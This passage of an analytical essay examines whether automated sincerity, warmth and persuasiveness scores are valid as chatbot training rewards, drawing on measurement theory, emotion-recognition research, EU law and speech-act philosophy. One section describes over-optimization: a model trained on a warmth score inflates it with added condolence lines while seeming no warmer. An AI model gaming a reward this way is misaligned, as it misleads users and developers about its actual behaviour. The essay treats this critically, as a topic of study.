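# The validity of automated sincerity, warmth and persuasiveness scores as training signals

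## How a score for tone becomes a training signal, and what makes it valid

Chatbot developers increasingly use software to score the tone of their models' replies, meaning how warm, empathetic, sincere or persuasive they are. The scorer is usually another language model, and it usually gives a number on a short scale. Some developers use these scores only to compare models, but others train models to raise them, and then it matters a good deal what the scores measure.

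Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father died on Tuesday and that they can't face ringing his friends. The chatbot answers, "I'm so sorry. You don't have to ring everyone yourself, and you don't have to start today. If you'd like, tell me about him and we can write one message together." An automatic scorer gives the reply 8 out of 10 for sincerity.

That 8 could describe the wording. The reply opens with a condolence, mentions the phone calls and avoids stock lines about time healing, and a scorer could give it an 8 for features like these. It could describe the impression on readers, so if a hundred people rated how sincere the writer seemed, their ratings would average about 8. It could describe the speaker's state, that is, whether the system has any feeling or intention that matches "I'm so sorry". Or it could describe the effect on the grieving person, who might feel less alone,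 feel nothing, or end the conversation.

A sincerity score could measure a reply's wording, the impression it gives, the writer's state of mind or the effect on the recipient, and these can easily diverge. A condolence keeps the same wording when a company pastes it into ten thousand conversations, a friend can write something clumsy and mean it, and a reply that strikes onlookers as sincere can leave the bereaved person unmoved. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as graders, borrows a distinction from the social sciences between everything people might mean by a word and the specific formulation that a measurement commits to. On this view, a score is valid only if one can interpret it in relation to that formulation. A sincerity score can't meet this condition until someone chooses which of the four it is meant to measure.

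### Routes from a score into training

The simplest way to use a tone score in training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce example replies word by word. They can generate ten replies to each prompt, score them for warmth and keep the highest-scoring one as the example. They can also have another model rewrite flat replies until the score passes a threshold. The score determines which text the model imitates, but the model never receives the score itself during training.

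In reinforcement learning the number enters directly. The model writes its own replies, each reply receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely. A common version maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the second term stops the model from drifting too far from where it began, and β sets how strongly. Everything the developer wants in the way of tone has to come in through the reward, and there are several ways to produce one.

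A reward model learns from preferences. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers then fit a model that gives each reply a number $r$, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{a preferred to b}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

A gap of 1 between two replies' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply. An LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade replies against a written rubric, can replace the annotators. Its grade either serves as the reward or decides which replies a reward model learns to prefer. Developers can also simulate a user by giving a language model a persona and a predicament. They let the chatbot talk to it, then ask it how it feels or what it now believes, and the change over the conversation becomes the reward. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue,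 has most of the components for this method but uses them only for evaluation. It includes simulated clients with personas and a judge model that grades conversation quality, personalization and persuasive effect on 9-point scales.

Each route tends to measure something different. Preferences record a reply's impression on annotators, who are not the person grieving. A judge grades wording or predicts an impression, depending on its rubric. A simulated user imitates the effect a reply might have on a person. None of them observes the speaker's state. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of emotion in AI systems, notes that preference training shows a model which phrases annotators rate highly, but not whether its comforting replies help anyone. The survey explains that developers rely on such substitutes because social emotions offer no quantity to reward as precise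 as a win in a game or a robot's battery level, and because it is hard to tell which remark in a long exchange changed someone's feelings.

These steps may form a chain, in which a judge labels the data for a reward model that then grades a chatbot. Each step is a measurement with its own faults, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how such faults compound through automated evaluation pipelines.

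### Reliability, constructs and criteria

Reliability is the consistency of a score when one judge grades the same reply twice, when two raters grade the same reply, or between two halves of one test. For tone it can be very low. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) had crowd workers compare the persuasiveness of 22 participants in dialogues. Their agreement was 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of persuasiveness, but still finds the overall ranking of the participants highly stable. This is possible because averaging many noisy judgements cancels much of the noise. Training gets some of the same benefit, since random errors in a reward push the model in no particular direction. A consistent error, such as extra marks for length, does not cancel, and measuring reliability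 will not reveal it.

A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem when testing for traits that nobody can observe directly, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the standard terms for it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as anxiety or, here, sincerity. Construct validity is the degree to which scores vary because the construct varies.

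"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction about sweat, the figure needs no interpretation. But if someone offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further correlations can distinguish the two explanations. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Similarly, a developer who reports that a warmth score predicts annotators' choices has not yet shown that the score measures warmth.

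A criterion is an outcome outside the score that one checks the score against. For persuasiveness, it might be a measured change of attitude. But a criterion can be as doubtful as the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test for compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings, and finding that the psychiatrist called an otherwise easygoing patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Rigidity, they remark, does not mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists". The same concern applies to sincerity scores that developers check against human ratings. These ratings measure perceived sincerity, so they are a good criterion if the score is meant to capture the impression a speaker makes, but a poor one if it is meant to capture the speaker's state.

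However, an LLM judge could in principle become a better measure of tone than the human ratings it is first checked against. Thermometers improved on touch in this way. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with what they felt. It then proved better than touch because its readings were more regular (melting points of one material hardly varied) and because a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. An LLM judge would need similar evidence, since higher agreement with the raters can't show that it is better than they are.

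AI researchers have taken up this vocabulary recently and unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Researchers also use the terms differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats "judgment validity" as one of four components of a judge's reliability, whereas the older tradition treats validity and reliability as separate.

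### Agreement where there should be some, and none where there should not

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished reliability from validity by how similar the measurement methods are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, while agreement between maximally different methods is evidence of validity. Comparing two runs of one judge therefore tests reliability, whereas checking the judge's grade against what a bereaved person reports a week later tests validity. Agreement between different measures of one construct is called convergent validity.

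Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, which researchers still often skip. A measure should not correlate too strongly with measures of other things. Every test combines a trait with a method, and the method affects the scores. In data from 1934 that they reprint, peers' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Yet across four traits, no peer rating correlated above 0.16 with a word-association test for the same trait. The ratings had little to do with courtesy as distinct from honesty, and may largely have reflected a general opinion of the child, known as the halo effect. An LLM judge that grades warmth, sincerity and persuasiveness in one pass could have the same problem, so three high scores may reflect a single general impression.

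The first alternative explanation to rule out for a language model's score is the model's general ability or size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers apply statistical models from human intelligence testing to benchmark results, the "capability" they measure is often a proxy for model size.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a score can fail to be valid. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct, as when an empathy score rewards condolences but ignores whether the reply shows an understanding of what the person wrote. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the construct affects the score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most relevant examples here, superficial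 fluency and verbosity.

Editing a judge's input can test for both kinds of failure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict stays the same under edits that should make no difference (invariance) and how often it changes under edits that should (sensitivity). A judge that answers 8 to everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims in four domains went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which way each edit moved the claim. With the judges set to comparable strictness, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. Agreement with human labels is also limited evidence that a judge is valid, because predictors that read only surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels on five public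 label sets.

These figures concern overclaiming, and judges of tone may do better or worse. The same method can be used for tone, but Chen and colleagues note that a change of register is then a relevant edit, although it is irrelevant to the accuracy of a claim. Suitable edits are easy to write for a score of wording. For a score of impressions, human readers have to establish which edits matter. For a score of the speaker's state, there may be no suitable edit, because two people can send the same "I'm so sorry" when only one of them means it.

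### How much disagreement noise can explain

When two scores for the same construct disagree, they may be measuring different things, or one or both may simply be noisy. A correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 helps to tell which. Treat each observed score as a true part plus random error, and let reliability be the share of the score's variance that comes from the true part. Independent errors leave the covariance of the two scores alone but inflate the variance of each, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one by a factor of $\sqrt{r_a r_b}$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two reliabilities. Dividing by that factor undoes the shrinkage:

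$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and the observed correlation between them is 0.25, correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.25 / 0.9, or about 0.28.

The reliabilities here are illustrative, but the 0.25 comes from *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), where it is the average agreement between automated persuasion tests in ranking the same fifteen models. The paper counts a test as reliable at 0.80 or above. If both tests had a reliability of exactly 0.80, the correction would raise the agreement only to 0.31, still below the paper's benchmark of 0.7 for two measures of one construct. The corrected agreement would reach 0.7 only if both tests had reliabilities of about 0.36, far below the 0.80 cutoff.

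The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If both scores come from the same LLM judge, they probably share some of its errors, which raises the observed correlation and makes the agreement look better than it is. No correction can show which of two disagreeing scores is right.

### Valid for evaluation, invalid for training

A score can do well on all these checks with existing models but become inaccurate once a model is trained on it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits its flaws. This is called over-optimization. Measurement theorists disagree about whether to call such a score invalid.

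Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and doesn't depend on how anyone uses the scores. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, likewise separate the claim that a thermometer measures temperature from the claim that employers may justifiably hire by IQ score. They argue that good intentions in using a test cannot repair defects in its measurement.

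Messick held that validity is a property of how people interpret scores and the actions they base on them, and that the consequences of using a test are part of the evidence. The American testing profession's joint *Standards*, quoted in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018), likewise ties validity to the "proposed uses of tests". Training is a different use from evaluation, so on this view a warmth score can be valid for comparing chatbots but invalid as a reward, and a developer who moves from one use to the other needs new evidence.

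In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests. If a model in training learns to raise its warmth score by adding a line of condolence, though readers find the replies no warmer, Messick would count the result against using the score in training, because it comes from construct-irrelevant variance. The causal account can reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Among the new replies, differences in the score come from the extra line rather than from differences in warmth, so the score no longer measures warmth there. If instead the score tracks warmth accurately and the model does come across as warmer, but lonely users come to depend on it, Borsboom and colleagues would call the score valid and the objection ethical. Messick would have the developer weigh the dependence as part of validation, but he too held that harm from an accurate measurement is a policy problem,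 and that harm counts against a measure only when a flaw in the measure caused it.

Messick's way of speaking is probably the safer habit for developers, since it leads them to ask the question about training before training starts. But the causal account is more demanding in one respect, because it requires the attribute to exist. Wording, readers' impressions and effects on listeners all exist. If a language model has no beliefs, feelings or intentions for its words to match, though, no score can validly measure its sincerity in the sense of the speaker's state, however closely that score agrees with human raters.

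## Do outward signs reveal emotion?

Engineers built software to infer people's feelings from their faces, voices or writing long before anyone graded a chatbot's tone. This field, called affect recognition, shows how much outward signs can reveal under favourable conditions, because the people it studies certainly have feelings, while a chatbot may not.

The usual assumption in the field is that each kind of feeling produces a characteristic sign, such as a scowl in anger, so an observer or a program can infer the anger from the scowl. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this the common view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found it in posters for preschool children, courtroom judgements about remorse, the training of American airport security staff and commercial software. Microsoft, for example, sold a service that it said could detect seven emotions and a neutral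 state from images of a face, on the grounds that people everywhere express them in the same way.

An observer can tell from an outward sign whether someone has a feeling only if the sign appears when the feeling is present and is absent when the feeling is absent. Emotion researchers call the first condition reliability (a different sense of the word from a score's agreement with itself) and the second specificity. If people scowl whenever they are angry but also whenever they concentrate, the scowl is reliable but not specific, and a program that infers anger from it will count many people who are only concentrating as angry. If only a few angry people scowl but nobody else does, the scowl is specific but not reliable, so the program can infer anger from a scowl but can infer little from the lack of one.

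### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and colleagues took their main figures on reliability from a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which pooled 89 results from 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In a typical study, researchers show people a film clip or photograph chosen to evoke an emotion such as disgust, ask them what they feel, and code their facial movements. The mean correlation between the intensity of the expected face and the measure of emotion was 0.32, and it ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 across emotions. The expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range from 15% to 25%. Researchers in this area commonly call a sign weakly reliable if it appears at least 20% of the time and strongly reliable if it appears at least 70% of the time.

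The result depends partly on how much of the predicted expression must appear. In a later version of the analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 when they required the full expression and 0.23 when they also accepted partial ones. The correlation was 0.30. Neither version of the analysis gives an average for specificity because, as Barrett and colleagues explain, most studies don't report how often the face appears without the emotion.

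Laboratory clips may be too dull to produce facial expressions, so studies of judo fighters who have just won a match are a useful check. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Only eight of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined the studies that others had cited as evidence that the smile signals happiness, and found none that unanimously supported the idea that this is its sole function. That is a demanding standard, since a smile can be informative about happiness even if it has other functions. But the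 judo results do suggest that smiling depends more on interacting with other people than on feeling happy.

### From the sign back to the feeling

Bayes' theorem shows what a reliability of 19% is worth to someone who sees only the face. Suppose the face appears in 19% of episodes of a feeling and in 10% of other moments, and that the person has the feeling 20% of the time. Only the 19% comes from the meta-analysis, and the other two figures are assumptions. Then

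$$P(\text{feeling}\mid\text{face})=\frac{0.19\times 0.20}{0.19\times 0.20+0.10\times 0.80}=\frac{0.038}{0.118}\approx 0.32$$

Out of 1,000 moments, the feeling is present in 200, and the face appears in 38 of those. The face also appears in 80 of the 800 moments without the feeling. If a program reports the feeling whenever the face appears, about two-thirds of its reports are therefore wrong. The face still carries some information, because it raises the probability of the feeling from 20% to 32% (the match with the mean correlation is a coincidence). Its absence lowers the probability only to 18%.

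Changing the assumptions shows how much specificity matters. If reliability rose from 19% to 70% and nothing else changed, the feeling would be present 64% of the time when the face appeared. Leaving reliability at 19% and cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% would raise that figure slightly more, to 70%. With the original reliability and false-alarm rates, if the feeling were present 5% of the time instead of 20%, it would accompany the face only 9% of the time, which is a serious problem for anyone screening a crowd.

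Witkower, Rule and Tracy, in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argue that Durán and Fernández-Dols drew the opposite conclusion from the one their meta-analysis supports. The association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and exceeds 76% of the meta-analytic effects in that field and personality research. They add that it would have been larger if the analysis had included some omitted studies, such as those that compare the same person at different moments. They are probably right that feelings affect faces, but a correlation of 0.30 means that either quantity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. A program that has to say what one person feels at a given moment needs a much stronger association.

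### Posed faces and agreed labels

Much of the evidence for the common view comes from people who were posing. When researchers ask students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to show how they would look after an insult, the students make fairly similar faces, which resemble the expected ones much more closely than spontaneous faces do. Barrett and colleagues report that the spontaneous expressions of people born blind are about as varied as everyone else's, but that sighted people are better at producing the textbook expressions of negative emotions on request. This suggests that people partly learn the textbook expressions by seeing them.

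Professional actors don't follow stereotypical expressions very closely either. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. The photographs show that richer situations produce more varied faces, even in people whose job is to convey emotion, though they can't show what the actors felt.

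Posing causes a second problem when researchers collect labels. A 2002 meta-analysis covered 87 studies of how people interpret faces. In 83 of them, participants chose from a fixed set of answers, usually a short list of emotion words, and only four studies used spontaneous expressions. The people in the other photographs did not feel the emotion they were showing, so a participant who picked "anger" for a scowl could only agree or disagree with other participants or the researcher, not be right or wrong about the person's feelings. Barrett and colleagues object that researchers routinely call this agreement "accuracy" and write of "recognizing" emotions when they have shown only that people infer them. A model trained on such labels learns to predict how observers tend to label a face. Speech data can have the same problem, since one corpus for training sincerity detectors consists of acted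 apologies.

In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) attribute some of the confusion about facial expressions to researchers treating three separate questions as one: what faces people make, how accurately observers infer what those people feel, and how observers respond to a face's appearance regardless of what the person feels. Posed photographs are good evidence only on the third question.

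Recent models agree very well with human judgments of emotion. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of fine-grained facial emotion on which models that process both images and text had seemed little better than random guessing. The paper attributes much of the failure to how the models were prompted and how their answers were extracted, and finds that models can agree with an individual expert at least as well as a second expert does. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nine emotions in what people said during therapy. Its agreement with six human raters averaged 0.743 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both are real achievements, but they only measure agreement with other observers.

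### Voices, bodies and situations

Barrett's critics argue that she and her colleagues tested too narrow a signal. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro concede that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, but argue that emotional signals also include gaze, voice, head and body movements and touch, and that how an expression unfolds over time matters. Alan Cowen, Keltner and colleagues ran a much larger study than earlier ones, using machine learning to look for 16 facial expressions in 6 million videos from 144 countries. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2020) posted on a neuroscience blog, each expression tended to occur in particular social contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

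Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with the idea that emotional expressions are universal, and Keltner had already replied in 2014 to a newspaper article by Barrett. They cited nearly 200 replications of the finding that people in very different cultures match faces to the same emotion words, and more than 100 studies of spontaneous expression.

The replications also measure only agreement among observers. The video study is harder to dismiss because the people in it were not posing for a psychologist, but it links facial expressions to situations, not to feelings. A guest who smiles at a wedding may be happy, polite or aware of the camera, and the video would look much the same in each case.

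Measuring more channels should still help. In the Bayes example, the face is 1.9 times as likely with the feeling as without it. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability of the feeling from 32% to 47%, and five such signs in all would raise it to 86%. But the signs may not be independent. A fighter who smiles for the audience probably also lifts his arms and brightens his voice for them, and then the three channels carry hardly more information about his happiness than one. Barrett and colleagues themselves recommend recording posture, gait, voice, physiology and surroundings together, so the two sides disagree less about what to measure than about how consistent they expect the patterns to be.

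### Tests against what people report feeling

The obvious criterion is what people say they feel. It is imperfect because people can misjudge their feelings or lack words for them, but it comes from the person who has the feeling.

In recent studies, automated face scores match self-reports well for pleasant feelings but inconsistently for other feelings. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* found strong correlations between automated scores of positive expression and people's own ratings of joy, but no significant correlation for sadness, perhaps because people watching a sad video barely move their faces. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* reported more favourable results for FaceReader, a commercial program, which it tested on two groups. The program's estimates of valence (how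 pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) correlated with self-reports at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in the other. In the group with the higher figure, the correlation was 0.55 for sadness and 0.60 for anger. Estimates of arousal (how calm or excited someone is) did not correlate significantly with self-reports in either group.

Software can fail to recognise negative expressions even when people pose them. In *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, Amano (2026) had 40 healthy young adults in Japan make positive, neutral and negative faces at a webcam. The software separated positive from neutral faces well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. A support service would mostly want to detect negative emotions, but kappa for negative against neutral faces was 0.15, which was not distinguishable from chance.

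El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models trained on observers' labels predict self-reports. They trained speech and text models on podcast clips that outside listeners had rated, then applied them to monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match, the speech model scored 0.48 for arousal against observers' ratings, but 0.029 against the speakers' own. Most models did better on valence, scoring about 0.3 against the speakers' ratings. That is close to the agreement between human observers and speakers on the same monologues, so training on observers' labels seems to have given the models the observers' limits too.

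El-Tawil and colleagues also found a large exception. The best model's agreement on valence reached 0.8 when the content mattered personally to the speaker, but fell to nearly zero when the content was trivial. The finding warrants some caution because the language model that made these predictions also graded how personally significant each passage was, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its grades by hand. It is still plausible, since someone describing a divorce usually makes their feelings about it fairly clear, whereas someone describing their commute could be in any mood.

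Training on self-reports from the start may help with arousal. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, 934 people made short smartphone recordings and rated how they felt at the time, and researchers trained models to predict the ratings. For people not in the training data, the correlations between predicted and actual ratings were 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. The words in the recordings were more predictive than the sound of the voice. The two studies use different measures and speakers, so the contrast on arousal is only suggestive.

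### Feelings inferred from words alone

If words carry most of the information about emotion, a language model might judge it well without seeing or hearing the speaker. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students at judging the emotions of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models and some of the students read transcripts, while the other students watched the original videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students.

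Emotion is harder to read in ordinary social media posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to upload screenshots of their own posts, 729 in all, and mark which of 27 emotions, or none, each one expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same screenshots, many of which included images. Agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On a score that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions, where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.40. Annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the writer averaged 0.32, and other annotators 0.28. These scores may somewhat overstate how well anyone can read felt emotion, because the writers marked what a post expressed and not what they had felt while writing it. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) likewise reports that language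 models' predictions failed to align with the emotions people disclosed about their own experiences.

The models in these tests are now a few generations old, and newer ones probably do better. But no model can recover a feeling that the text gives no clue to, and the difference between the two kinds of text probably matters more than which model is used. People who tell a stranger about the worst day of their life usually explain what happened and how they reacted, while people who post a photograph of their lunch don't explain either.

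Language models are also good at inferring likely emotions from a situation, without any outward sign from the person. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. These tests have set answers, so a model can do well by knowing how emotions usually work. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), Gemini and GPT-4.1 estimated which emotions a clip would evoke, and the pattern of their estimates was fairly close to that of human viewers' ratings. In the same way, a model that learns that someone's father has died can guess that the person feels grief. The guess will usually be right, but it will be wrong if the person mainly feels relief.

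### What carries over to a chatbot's own words

Reading feelings from human writing works, to the extent that it does, because writers describe their feelings and because their situations make some feelings likely. Neither reason applies to a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry". The chatbot learned to describe feelings from human text, in which condolences follow deaths. The situation is the user's, so we can infer from it only what a person in the conversation would probably feel. A synthetic voice or an animated face would not add a bodily sign of emotion, since developers can give it whatever tone or expression they like.

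We can't use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a system that writes a phrase of condolence has the feeling it expresses. We would need to know how often the phrase appears with the feeling and how often without it, and nobody has a set of known cases of either kind. If the phrase is equally common in both cases, reading it should not change anyone's estimate. Rewarding a model for condolences brings the two frequencies closer together, because the reward makes the phrase more common whether or not any feeling accompanies it.

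Researchers can instead examine a model's internal activations. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) does this for two small open models, using short stories about characters who feel a given emotion. It maps where each emotion is represented in the activations and checks whether the map stays the same when a different model writes the stories. A stable map would be evidence that a model represents emotions consistently. But a model needs some representation of sadness to write about a sad character, so the map would not show that the model itself feels sad.

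Testing any internal marker of emotion also involves a circularity that Barrett and colleagues describe in research on people. To show that a change in the brain or heartbeat marks anger, researchers must already know when someone is angry. They can at least ask a person, but a chatbot's answer is more of the text they wanted to check.

### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition for reasons close to those of Barrett and colleagues. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability as key shortcomings of such systems, the same three that the 2019 review names. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics,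 such as their face, voice or walk. Software that detects a smile is outside the definition unless it also infers an emotion.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. The ban would normally cover an employer who scores emotion in call-centre workers' voices. Elsewhere emotion recognition is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk assessment. Whoever uses it must also tell the people exposed to it.

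The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, changed part of this timetable. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties for this category now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, so the ban for workplaces and schools stands. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports that the duty to notify people took effect in August 2026.

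Because the definition requires biometric data, it excludes most inference from text. A program that guesses a customer's mood from the sound of a phone call is an emotion recognition system, but one that guesses it from the wording of an email is not, even though the evidence suggests that wording often reveals more. The definition also excludes scores for a chatbot's own warmth or sincerity, since they don't infer a person's emotions.

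## What a sincerity score measures

People who apologise express regret whether or not they feel any. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle applies the same point to speech in general. A statement expresses a belief, a promise expresses an intention and a request expresses a wish, whether or not the speaker has them. Each act is sincere if the speaker really is in the state it expresses, and Searle calls that state the act's sincerity condition.

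The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch without intending to go. The promise is defective, but it is still a promise, whereas someone who tries to name a ship without the authority to do so hasn't named it. A reply can likewise express sorrow insincerely, so a judge can tell from the wording that it expresses sorrow, but can't tell from that alone whether it is sincere.

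Speech acts also express states of different strengths. Imploring expresses a stronger desire than requesting, and "I'm heartbroken for you" expresses more sorrow than "I'm sorry to hear that". Someone who feels only mild sympathy can say "I'm sorry to hear that" sincerely, but not "I'm heartbroken for you". So making a chatbot's condolences more emphatic makes it harder for them to be sincere, even if they sound more sincere.

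The critic Lionel Trilling, in *Sincerity and Authenticity*, defined sincerity in similar terms, as "congruence between avowal and actual feeling". He also noticed that announcing one's sincerity tends to weaken it. "I sincerely believe" carries less weight than "I believe", and readers don't take "Yours sincerely" at the end of a letter as a declaration.

### Truth, accuracy and authenticity

A sincere statement can be false. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished sincerity, saying what one believes, from accuracy, taking care to believe what is true. A review of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who shouts a warning about a bear when the approaching figure is an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, but the speaker believes it and may have looked as carefully as anyone could.

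Speakers can also deceive without saying anything they believe is false. A car dealer who has never sold a particular model can truthfully say that no customer has complained about its brakes. Williams counted such misleading suggestions as deceit, because listeners rely on more than the literal words. A judge given only the dealer's sentence would find nothing insincere in it.

Authenticity demands more than sincerity, because it requires that the feelings and commitments people express really be their own. According to Williams, Rousseau thought that truthful people need only be frank about what they find in themselves. Diderot, whose account Williams preferred, thought that people find a shifting mixture of moods and fantasies, and have to work for years to make a stable self out of it. Trilling described how people can be sincere without being authentic. Society expects them to seem sincere,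 and the most effective way to seem sincere is to be sincere, so they end up sincerely playing the part of a sincere person. For example, a manager who learned to praise staff warmly by taking a course, and now means it, is sincere, but a colleague might still call the praise inauthentic.

Perceived sincerity is an audience's impression of how sincere a speaker is, and it can differ greatly from actual sincerity. In a play, an actor tells his character's brother, "I'm sorry for everything I did to you," and half the audience cries. The actor did nothing to the brother and has nothing to regret, but he isn't insincere either, since he isn't apologising to anyone. If he brings on real tears by thinking of a death in his own family, he feels sadness but still no regret.

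In the second case, a worker at a pension company reads "I'm very sorry for your loss" from a screen. Somebody else wrote the words, but the worker can mean them, just as people can mean the verses in cards they buy. The worker might mean them on the first call of the day and be thinking about something else by the ninth, and the two recordings could sound the same.

A neighbour writes to a widow: "I put off writing because I didn't know what to say. He still has my ladder. Keep it. I think of him when I look at the gutters." The neighbour is grieving and means every word, but an automated judge that favours fluent condolences might well give this letter a low score, even though it would give a high one to an actor.

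### The Sincere Apology Corpus

The best-known data for training software to detect sincerity come from people who were acting. *Sincerity in Acted Speech*, by Baird, Coutinho and colleagues, describes 912 recordings of apologies by 32 speakers, made in a studio at Columbia University in 2015 and 2016. According to *The Sincere Apology Corpus (SinA-C)* (2019), the page from which researchers can request the data, the speakers were professional actors and other artists. Each read six sentences, ranging from "Sorry" to "It was never my intention to offend you, for this I am very sorry." One of the six politely declines an offer and isn't really an apology.

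The speakers read every sentence in four ways: in a monotone, with marked changes of pitch, quickly, and slowly. Nobody asked them to be sincere in some recordings and insincere in others, and they were addressing an imaginary person they had done nothing to. By Searle's definition, then, the recordings contain no regret for the words to match or fail to match.

The labels came from 22 volunteers aged 18 to 22, who answered the question "How sincere was the apology you just heard?" on a scale from 0 to 4. Baird and colleagues rescaled each volunteer's ratings to a mean of zero and the same spread, then averaged them for each recording. They labelled a recording "sincere" if its average was above zero and "not sincere" otherwise, which gave 478 sincere recordings and 434 others. "Sincere" therefore means roughly "more sincere-sounding than the average recording in this set". If every speaker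 had sounded much more sincere, about half the recordings would still have counted as "not sincere".

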